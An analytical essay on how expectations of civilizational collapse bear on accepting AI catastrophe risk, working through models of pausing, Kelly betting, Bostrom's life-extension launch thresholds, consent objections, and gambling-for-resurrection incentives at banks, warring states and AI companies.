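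*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how coordination changes the probability of global catastrophe. In its baseline, that probability is 80% if developers race, 6.7% if everyone complies with a 24-month mutual pause, and 2.3% if everyone complies with a 36-month pause. The shorter pause raises the probability of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 20% to 93%, so racing would be the better choice only if other causes had more than about a 79% chance of ending civilization during those two years.

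These results come from a model that its author fitted to assumed levels of danger, and they change with the assumptions. If AI takes 36 months to develop at full speed instead of 18, the same two-year pause leaves a 26% risk. The pause also becomes harder to maintain over the two years, because the time a follower would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to under six. Developers may therefore abandon a pause that would benefit all of them.

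**Everyone knows the numbers.** The rate at which research makes AI safer is the least certain figure in the calculation. Gan observes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Gan's model uses a condition that it traces to Binder and Bostrom: a month's pause is worth

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard that still lies ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for the month.

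In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. At the start, a month's pause removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The w in this scenario comes from AI systems already in use, and a background hazard from other causes would add to it. The background hazard would have to reach about 12% a month before the first month's pause did more harm than good. If it were 1% a year, the pause would still be worthwhile even if safety research were only 3% as productive as Gan assumes. A pause that keeps safety research at its usual level stops being worthwhile around month 16, because by then the current system is itself dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

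If the risk of the finished system is also uncertain, a fixed launch date is a poor plan. Bostrom considers a system whose true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. The system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk, so even a dangerous system sometimes passes. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Someone who would accept a 33% risk, as in the last row of the table, should refuse to launch before the test but might reasonably launch after a pass, though another test could still be worth the wait. The expectation of collapse, which is the same throughout, affects how much risk people should accept, but the decision also depends on what testing shows and on whether people are willing to act on a bad result.

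### The objection that nobody should stake everything

In 2023 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, compared Aaronson's case for proceeding with AI to a gambler's mistake. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the objection that March, science and technology are generally excellent bets, and a civilization should keep making them as long as it could survive losing. With AI, it might lose everything and be unable to bet again.

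The objection relies on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and pays even money, the rule is to stake 20% of what one has on each toss. A gambler who stakes everything every time has higher average winnings but a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten tosses. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* explains that the average over many gamblers is a poor guide for one person who plays repeatedly, because a player who goes broke cannot bet again.

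*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out that the Kelly criterion maximizes the long-run growth of a gambler's money, but maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Such a person refuses any bet that might leave them with nothing, because having nothing is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale.

But a gambler who sits out a round keeps their money, while a civilization that declines to build AI can still be destroyed by something else. If waiting also carries some chance of ruin, launching and waiting are both infinitely bad on the logarithmic scale, so it can't be used to rank them. The obvious way to choose is to take the option with the lower chance of ruin, as Binder's rule does. Zvi makes the exception explicit, advising a pass if more good opportunities are coming but taking the bet if the future "otherwise looks sufficiently bleak".

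*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* gives an example of how staking everything can be right. A town has only enough money to save one resident in 1,024, but can bet it repeatedly on a coin that doubles the stake 51% of the time. If the town bets everything until it either goes broke or can save everyone, each resident has a 1 in 840 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,024 if it doesn't bet. One objection, made in a reply to the paper, is that if the town could divide its money as finely as it liked, it could follow Kelly's rule, betting only a fraction of its money each time, and be certain to save everyone eventually.

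The reply depends on the town having unlimited time, but it includes the most useful point in Alexander's objection, which is that developers can take part of the AI gamble in smaller steps. They can release weaker systems first, restrict what those systems may do, and learn from failures that people survive. Where this is possible, staking everything at once is a mistake even for someone who expects collapse. Expecting collapse can excuse only the part of the gamble that developers cannot break up, such as the first use of a system too powerful to shut down.

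How bleak the future has to be to justify more risk depends partly on how much time there is. Zvi (2018), in *The Art of the Overbet*, describes a film character who owes the Russian mob $15,000 by the next day and has only $10,000, so he looks for a poker game. Zvi writes, "There's a deadline. We don't have time for Kelly." Some professional sports gamblers are in a position closer to civilization's. They carefully stake 1% to 3% of their money at a time, but living expenses use up most of their profits, so caution alone will never make them secure. A background hazard, like those expenses, is a reason to take larger risks than Kelly's rule allows if careful progress can't keep up with it. A hazard of 1% a year is much less urgent than a debt due tomorrow, and in Binder's example it justifies a 9% risk after eight years of preparation.

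The case for a large gamble on AI assumes that winning once makes civilization safe. Alexander's concern about repeated bets also applies if each success instead leads to a more powerful system and another 10% risk, because the chance of surviving seven such gambles is only 48%. Anyone who accepts a high risk because they expect AI to end the world's dangers should therefore be confident that it will also end the need for more such gambles.

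Zvi doubted that the Kelly criterion really divided Alexander from Aaronson. He thought both would refuse a 10% risk of ruin until they could greatly improve the odds, and both would go ahead at 1% while still trying to reduce the risk. They disagreed about the actual risk, which Aaronson put at about 2% and Alexander at least ten times higher. Under Binder's rule, refusing 10% and accepting 1% makes sense if the yearly percentage fall in AI risk is between 9 and 99 times the yearly background hazard. If AI risk is falling by 10% a year, the background hazard must be between 0.1% and 1.1% a year, or roughly a 10% to 67% chance of catastrophe within a century.

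## When the expected doom is one's own death

Binder's rule weighs AI risk against the chance that civilization ends. Each person also faces ageing, which kills nearly everyone who escapes other dangers. Bostrom's comparison of AI with heart surgery fits this personal danger best, because nobody knows whether civilization has a fatal condition, but every person alive has one. Bostrom builds his models on that fact, taking the person-affecting view and looking for the launch date that would give people alive today the most life or the best life.

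### A break-even point for life expectancy

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let m₀ be a person's yearly mortality without it and m₁ their mortality after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant mortality m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years, so the two futures are worth q₀/m₀ and q₁/m₁. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases expected life when

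(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which is the same as

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without AI, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). The annual death rate without AI, m₀, is therefore 2.5%. For m₁ he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person could expect to live about 1,400 years. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%, if quality of life stays the same, and 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good.

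Nearly all of this tolerance comes from the assumption that AI would cure ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. At that level, launching and not launching give the same average number of years, but launching carries a 97% chance of dying today. Bostrom told a critic that saying the model shows such a risk to be acceptable could be "highly misleading." He also writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

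The threshold is much lower if people value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, on which doubling the amount of life makes it worth only about 67% more. That lowers the 72% to 61%. The curve is fairly mild. Someone who followed it would refuse an even chance of immediate death in exchange for twice as much life, but would accept it for about 2.6 times as much, which many people would surely still refuse.

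The model also treats death as the worst result, but some of the paper's readers objected that a few people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the basic threshold would fall to 49%. Bostrom also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than the model implies.

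### Waiting for a safer launch

If safety research reduces the danger over time, people who want to live as long as possible should launch when AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. This is close to Binder's rule, with personal mortality in place of the danger to civilization. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the result is 19%, far below 97%. With a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom finds that the best wait is eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years.

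Discounting at 3% lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because the centuries that a success would bring count for less while an early death is nearly as bad as before. If life after the launch is much better, discounting shortens the waits instead, because impatient people want that life sooner. With discounting, doubled quality of life and diminishing value combined, the waits are 1.1 and 8.4 years, and the risks at launch are 18% and 21%. The adjustments that move the now-or-never threshold between 97% and 44% therefore make little difference to the risk at which people should launch, as long as safety keeps improving at this rate.

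Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before a capable system exists and a pause between building it and releasing it. In his scenarios, safety progress during the pause cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is nine months when today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years when it is 50%.

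If people can also choose when the system is built, the model often shows that sooner is better. In a scenario where the system would otherwise arrive in ten years, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% or 50% is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

This plan works only if developers actually pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that any lead would be only a few months. That is too short for most of the pauses his model recommends. Governments could impose a longer one, but he lists many ways that might go wrong, such as development moving to less scrupulous places, or computing power building up during the pause and making later progress more explosive. If a pause is unlikely to hold, rushing to build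 the system gives up years of safety research for a period of study that may never happen.

### How little the expectation of collapse adds

Suppose a person comes to believe that civilization has an extra 0.1% chance of ending each year, and that a successful AI would remove this danger. Their annual mortality without AI rises from 2.5% to 2.6%, and the basic threshold only from 97.1% to 97.3%. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to this belief and to a much more pessimistic one.

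| How the person values life, in a now-or-never choice | Highest worthwhile AI risk, no extra danger | With an extra 0.1% a year | With an extra 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97.1% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 44.2% | 45.2% | 52.7% |
| Discounted, and life after AI twice as good | 72.1% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| The same, with extra life worth less and less | 61.1% | 61.6% | 65.6% |

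Even an extra danger of 1% a year never raises the threshold by more than nine percentage points, and the choice of discount rate matters far more. So when someone with this outlook says they would accept a high AI risk because civilization is doomed, most of their tolerance comes from the hope of escaping old age, and they would accept nearly as much risk in a safe world.

This changes for people who would not otherwise age. If everyone already had the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, AI offered no other benefit, and civilization faced no danger, the threshold would be zero. Adding a 0.1% annual danger to civilization would raise it to 58%, and adding a 1% annual danger would raise it to 93%. Bostrom agrees that if people could become individually and collectively safe, their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

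A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would have a similar effect. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although its recommendations depend on that likelihood.

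Collapse also matters more to the timing of a launch than the table suggests. In Bostrom's timing model, with AI risk falling by 10% a year, an extra 1% annual risk of collapse raises the acceptable AI risk from 19% to 24%. If AI risk starts at 50%, it shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 6.8. But the model assumes that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. That lower rate is better for estimating deaths during a short delay. With it, the extra risk of collapse more than doubles the acceptable AI risk, from about 6% to about 14%.

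The effect depends strongly on age. Healthy people in their early twenties are unlikely to die in the next few years, so their own mortality gives them hardly any reason to hurry. If they expect collapse at 1% a year, the rule lets them accept a risk of about 9%, all of it because of the collapse. Someone old enough to have a 5% chance of dying within the year could accept about 32% even if they expected no collapse. An old person who thinks civilization is safe may therefore have stronger selfish reasons to gamble on AI than a young person who expects it to collapse. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

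Bostrom also tests what happens if mortality doubles to 1 in 20 a year once a capable system exists, perhaps because weaker AI has spread bioweapons or helped start a war. For the danger of collapse to do this alone, it would have to be 2.5% a year, or 92% over a century. He calls the effect on the best pause "fairly modest." That is accurate for many of his cases, but some pauses shorten a great deal. These are the results when the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then:

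| AI risk if launched today | Best pause at normal mortality | Best pause at doubled mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | none |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last 1.3 years because the rapid safety gains end then. In the most dangerous case, people facing doubled mortality launch at a risk of about 40%, compared with 32% for people facing the normal rate. The higher mortality makes them skip the later years of research, when safety improves slowly, but they still wait through the period of rapid gains.

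Collapses from which humanity would recover matter more in these models than in a comparison of humanity's long-term prospects, because someone killed in a nuclear war gains nothing if civilization recovers centuries later. Bostrom makes this point about wars, engineered pandemics and a general breakdown of order. A person who considers only people now alive should therefore include many disasters that someone concerned with extinction would leave out.

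### Wealth matters less than longer life

Bostrom's result depends on AI extending lives, whereas the benefit in Chad Jones's model of how long to run a risky AI is faster economic growth. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. Running it longer leaves people richer if they survive but makes survival less likely. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ times what a person consumes in a year.

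Suppose growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is currently worth six years' consumption. Society should then stop once a year of life is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If doubling people's consumption halves the value of one more dollar, the AI should run for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
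- If doubling it cuts the value of one more dollar by three-quarters, the AI should run for only four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is about 4%.

At an extinction risk of 2% a year, g/δ is now five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should not run the AI at all.

With the stronger curvature, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth more valuable, which would justify at most a one-time 14% risk of extinction. Doubling everyone's remaining life would justify a 50% risk without making anyone richer, if all years count equally. Extra years make up for the years people could lose much more directly than extra consumption does. According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's work, people could tolerate a much greater total risk if AI can reduce mortality.

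If, without AI, people would simply stay about as rich as they are now, a comfortable society has reason to accept only a few per cent risk from AI, and much less if it cares about later generations. To justify a higher risk, advocates who point to stagnation or national debt would have to argue that AI will also keep people alive.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's models give no weight to future generations, and giving them even a little changes the results. One reader of the paper recalculated the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

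Another commenter argued that, under the person-affecting view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. In the basic model, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the gamble. If our ancestors had reasoned this way whenever someone offered such a chance, we would probably not be here.

Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one plausible part of a more complex morality, and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies by itself. His earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same way. He also argued that governments behave more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on today's amenities than on problems like nuclear waste.

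The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would give the near-term benefits of AI more weight than Bostrom does. He argues that policy should usually aim to help the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that highly speculative claims about the next million years should not reduce these people's interests to almost nothing. People who share this outlook cite falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions as evidence that few people care strongly about the distant future. They also cite Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad when given no further explanation.

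Barnett's argument is a good reason to count the deaths that delay would allow. If AI would end nearly all deaths, each year of delay means about 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A year's delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people now alive. Research might well achieve that while the risk is high, but not once the risk is down to a few per cent.

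The evidence about what people want supports him less. It suggests that they care about the future less than some philosophers think they should, but the models assume that they don't care at all. Nearly all parents would care whether their children could have children. In the reader's example, the case for launching within months disappears if people would give up even a tenth of their extra centuries for later generations.

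### A bargain that kills most people

Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, found a disturbing implication in this. In the basic model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the first one worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

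Bostrom first answered that the basic model leaves out how benefits are distributed, and that the later models are more realistic. The critic replied that the same comparison applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk reaches 32%, even though waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. The equivalent bargain would kill about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

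Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are identical. Most people would agree that the two differ. This distinction is less persuasive as a defence of a developer who releases a system while believing that it has a 32% chance of killing everyone, because releasing it is also an action.

His last answer was that people who care about equality may dislike a bargain in which some die and others live for centuries, even if a fair lottery chooses who survives. The two cases do differ in this way, but the difference favours the one in which everybody might die. Someone who prefers that case for this reason must think equality is worth an additional risk of extinction.

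### Consent and what people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation and risks only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history.

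Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume. He expects that if you asked average people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would think you had lost your mind rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. A defender of the models could say that such people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when everyone might die as a result.

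Bostrom's paper addresses one version of this doubt. Some people feel that 70 years or so is a full life and that more would add little, and he accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if they are right. He suspects that the feeling comes from the illness and loneliness that now accompany old age, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would risk it for centuries more, since most of these patients were unwilling to give up much time even for excellent health.

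On consent, Bostrom told another critic that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but knowing the odds still helps. He also expects that the decision about AI will not be fully legitimate whatever he writes, so he thinks it is useful to ask how different people might want to influence it. This is a fair defence of publishing the calculation, but it doesn't address Häggström's worry that powerful people will treat the calculation as permission. Häggström names Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as someone whose ambition might make him receptive to it.

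People who die waiting for a launch did not consent to the delay either. Someone dying this year might want to take a risk that a healthy majority would refuse, and no launch date can satisfy both. But Häggström's majority would probably not choose the date that suits the dying. The world's median age is in the early thirties, and for most people younger than that, waiting a few years carries little risk of death. Even if they voted purely out of self-interest, they would have good reason to wait for a safer launch, unless they expected civilization to collapse first.

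## The case that leaders gamble because others bear the loss

A leader who hurries AI to escape ageing takes a risk that many other people also have some reason to want, because ageing threatens everyone. But a chief executive whose company is about to go bankrupt, or a president about to lose office, faces a danger that most people don't share. Such a leader may gamble because losing would leave them little worse off than doing nothing. This is called gambling for resurrection, and the standard example is an insolvent bank.

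### How an insolvent bank gambles

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and debts of 100. If it closes today, its creditors get 95 and its owners get nothing. The owners could instead put everything into a gamble that pays 130 with 20% probability and 40 otherwise.

| | Bank closes now | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Average result of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
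| Creditors | 95 | 100 | 40 | 52 |
| Total | 95 | 130 | 40 | 58 |

The gamble lowers the expected total from 95 to 58, but the owners gain from it. They keep the 30 left over after a win, and limited liability means that after a loss they lose only what they have invested. The creditors lose 43 on average, of which 6 goes to the owners and 37 is destroyed.

Creditors who saw this coming would withdraw their money. But if the government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to check what the bank is doing, and the insurer bears the loss. In this example, the insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 48.

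The same owners would refuse the gamble if the bank were healthier, with assets above about 109. The gamble adds 35 to the bank's assets or subtracts 55. With assets of 120, the owners' stake would be worth 20, and gambling would reduce it to 11 on average. If assets were below 65, even a win would not cover the debts, so the owners would have nothing to gain.

*Last Resort Gambles, Risky Debt and Liquidation Policy* (2006) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In it, a firm can take on a project that raises its current profits but bankrupts the firm if the project fails. The firm gambles when demand for its products falls, but never if its debts exceed a certain level, because interest payments would leave the owners too little of the gain. So being closer to ruin doesn't always make gambling more attractive.

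In the same model, a firm without debt also gambles in a downturn. Its owner bears the whole loss, and the gamble raises the value of the firm, so nobody has grounds to object. Accepting a large risk when little is left can be sensible, as it was in the simple choice between launching AI now and never launching it. The insolvent bank has an agency problem, a conflict between the person who decides and the people who bear the consequences.

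### Why the threat of removal can prolong a war

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. In their model, a leader knows much more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting. The public can't judge the decision itself, so it removes leaders whose wars go badly. This deters reckless wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end. If a settlement means certain removal and fighting on offers a 20% chance of victory, then fighting on gives the leader a 20% chance of staying in office, however many more soldiers die.

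The public can't easily get rid of this incentive. If it treated defeated leaders more gently, aggressive leaders would have less to fear from starting wars. And since it judges by results, it will sometimes remove a leader who made the best decision in a difficult case but was unlucky.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) argues that better information would not be enough to solve the problem. In their model, everybody knows how the conflict is going. The outcome for a country is a number between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that each potential supporter backs the leader. The leader needs a majority of these people and cares only about staying in office. If there are 200 of them, their formula gives the leader about an 8% chance of staying in office when the outcome is 0.4, 50% when it is 0.5, and 92% when it is 0.6.

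A leader who expects an outcome of 0.4 can raise the chance of staying in power from 8% to 46% by taking a gamble with equal chances of ending at 0.2 and 0.6. The average outcome for the country is still 0.4. The leader would do just as well with an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.6, which is worse for the country on average. A leader who expects 0.6 would refuse an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8, because it would lower the chance of staying in power from 92% to 54%.

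A losing leader gambles because a moderate defeat and a disastrous one both mean almost certain removal. The public would be better off if it could commit to sparing leaders who start from a weak position, but after a defeat it has no reason to follow through.

Goemans and Fey illustrate this with Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. German leaders expected to lose the war if nothing changed, but they also knew the campaign would probably bring in the United States. The army's commander, Hindenburg, wrote that they counted on war with America. When the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken about the submarines, the Admiralty asked in return what position he expected to be in without them that autumn, when exhaustion would force Germany to beg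 for peace. On 2 April, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. The Admiralty's argument is very close to the argument that people should risk AI because civilization is failing anyway.

Goemans and Fey argue that much of the disaster Germany's rulers feared threatened only the rulers themselves. They had refused to share power with the working class, so they needed conquests and reparations to reward people for their sacrifices, and they feared that a modest peace would bring revolution. British leaders could offer the vote instead, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. Ordinary Germans could presumably have lived with a modest peace much more easily than the monarchy could.

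But Bethmann Hollweg also believed that Germany's existence was at stake, so this case does not cleanly separate the threat to the leaders from the threat to the nation. Goemans and Fey chose the case for its importance and offer it as a demonstration, not as a substitute for a test on many wars.

### Distressed banks usually become more careful

An incentive to gamble does not guarantee that people will act on it. Economists have often assumed that troubled banks do, and Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, quote an earlier paper that calls it typical behaviour. The three economists report a large test of this assumption in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020). (Moral hazard is the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear the cost.)

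They studied 15,915 American banks from 1985 to 1994, a period that includes the savings and loan crisis, and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014, which includes the global financial crisis. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for equity as a share of assets and for the size of the loss it could absorb compared with the usual swings in its earnings. Distressed banks were roughly ten times as likely as the average bank to fail within three years, so they were the banks most likely to have had little left to lose.

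Outside the crisis years, distressed banks increased their equity over the following year by about 0.8% of assets, compared with other banks at the same time. The increase was large for banks whose equity averaged only 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They also shrank their assets by about 8% and cut their dividends by between a quarter and a third. They lowered the interest rates they paid on deposits, whereas a gambling bank would be expected to offer high rates to attract depositors. Their earnings became less volatile, and they lent less to their own executives.

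Banks were sometimes less careful. During the global financial crisis, distressed banks that received no government money raised their equity by only about 0.3% of assets. Even those that eventually failed had shrunk and cut dividends, and their debt rose relative to their assets mainly because of heavy losses.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that some individual banks probably gamble, and that the others might have become even more careful if they hadn't been tempted to gamble. Banks might also take risks that don't show up in these measures. The earlier studies they review have mixed results. One found that American banks whose share prices had slumped made their portfolios riskier, while another found that insurers hit hard by the financial crisis reduced their risk.

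The average result is still strong evidence against assuming that desperate organizations usually gamble. The incentive in the bank example exists, but other forces seem to outweigh it. Depositors can withdraw their money, other firms can refuse to deal with a reckless bank, managers want to protect their reputations, and regulators can close a bank before it has lost everything. In 1991 Congress passed a law that made regulators intervene earlier, and for the next few years distressed banks rebuilt their equity over 50% faster than before. The difference had disappeared by the second period, and the study could not explain why.

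### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

*Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans's study of 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, suggests that political leaders also become more cautious when they are in danger of losing office. The gambling theory predicts the opposite. A leader who expects to lose power within weeks has only those weeks in office to lose, and so should be more likely to start an international crisis. The study estimated each leader's risk of losing office and of starting a crisis, while allowing each risk to affect the other.

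The average leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start one as those with a high risk, even though victory helped leaders stay in power and so gave insecure leaders a reason to gamble.

The study had to assume that some factors affect one risk but not the other in order to separate the two effects. For example, it assumed that a leader's age affects the chance of losing office but has no direct effect on the chance of starting a crisis. This is debatable, since older leaders may well be more or less aggressive than younger ones.

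The evidence favours the gambling theory when leaders refuse to end a lost war, which is also different from starting a crisis. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared the fates of leaders in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after a defeat. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely both to lose power and to suffer exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous, so they had little reason to settle for a moderate one. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

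These findings are compatible. A leader at peace still has something to protect, even if only a comfortable retirement, whereas a leader who will go to prison after any defeat does not. Chiozza and Goemans measured the risk of losing office, which is a poor guide to what happens to a leader afterwards.

*Peace at What Price?* (2015) finds that a leader's own public is more likely to punish them for failing to win a war if it can link them to the decision to enter it. Prorok (2013) argues that in civil wars, this risk of punishment gives the leaders responsible a reason to prolong a losing fight. But Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) find that replacing the foreign minister shortens wars that end in defeat, which suggests that some leaders escape punishment by letting a minister take the blame. If AI companies work similarly, a founder who has promised investors superintelligence will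 find it harder to slow down than a successor who made no such promise.

### Private doom at an AI company

An AI company can be close to failure while the rest of the world is doing fine. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) explains how this might happen. The most advanced models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months. Chinese and open-source developers, who are only a few months behind, give similar models away. If one of the leading companies went bankrupt, its shareholders and staff would suffer, but most of its customers could switch to another model.

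Suppose such a company could save itself by releasing a powerful system before it was fully tested. The owners would receive much of the benefit while everyone on Earth shared the danger. The public would be in the position of the bank's creditors, without having agreed to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously". A government about to lose an election, or a country about to lose its lead in AI, might face a similar temptation.

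The agency problem disappears if everyone faces the same catastrophe. A leader who believes that a pandemic will probably kill everybody, and that only AI can prevent it, has the same reason to gamble as any member of the public who agrees about the odds. The leader may be badly wrong about those odds, but is not sacrificing other people for a private benefit. So expecting civilization to collapse does not by itself lead anyone to gamble for resurrection, because that requires a leader to expect a loss that the public would mostly escape.

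A danger can also be shared within one country but not beyond it. The national bankruptcy that Musk says only AI can prevent would hurt most Americans, so the president and voters might agree to take a risk to avoid it. People in other countries would bear the same risk of AI catastrophe for a much smaller benefit. The whole country would then be gambling with the safety of people elsewhere, even if its president served Americans faithfully.

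### When losing also kills the gambler

The owners of a failed bank can walk away, but an executive whose AI kills everyone dies too. This limits how much risk a selfish executive would take. Suppose that waiting means certain bankruptcy, and releasing the system now gives the company an even chance of survival unless the AI kills everyone. Let B be how bad bankruptcy is for the executive, as a fraction of how bad death is. Waiting costs B, and releasing costs p + (1 − p) × B/2, where p is the probability of extinction. Releasing is better for the executive when

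p < B/(2 − B).

An executive who considers bankruptcy half as bad as dying would accept up to a 33% risk of extinction. If bankruptcy is a tenth as bad as dying, the limit is about 5%, and if it is a hundredth as bad, about 0.5%. A large gamble on extinction is therefore in someone's private interest only if they consider losing nearly as bad as dying. Some rulers might, because they would face execution after a defeat, but the founder of a failed technology company would not, because they will usually still be rich.

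But even the smallest of these risks is enormous for everyone else. A 0.5% chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, in exchange for a 50% chance of saving one company. The executive's fear of death is a good safeguard against a 30% risk but does little to prevent a 0.5% one.

Leaders may also take greater risks because they underestimate the danger. An executive who would accept a 0.5% risk but thinks the system is ten times safer than it is will unknowingly accept a risk of 5%. People have a strong motive to make this mistake when the truth would ruin their company.

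Neither explanation fits every AI leader well. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes Dario Amodei for going ahead although he sees a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe for civilization. Someone who gives those odds is hardly ignoring the danger. If the odds referred only to extinction, and he were acting purely to avoid bankruptcy in the situation above, he would have to consider bankruptcy between 18% and 40% as bad as dying. More likely, he expects very large benefits or believes that others will build the technology if he doesn't. The page considers the second possibility and argues that a company that feels forced to continue should be begging world leaders to stop everyone.

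The bank example applies most directly to disasters that the gambler would survive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), models that can hack companies or help develop bioweapons could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do. An attack using such a model could kill many people and leave the model's developer with legal claims far larger than it could pay. Limited liability would then protect the developer's shareholders just as it protects the bank's.

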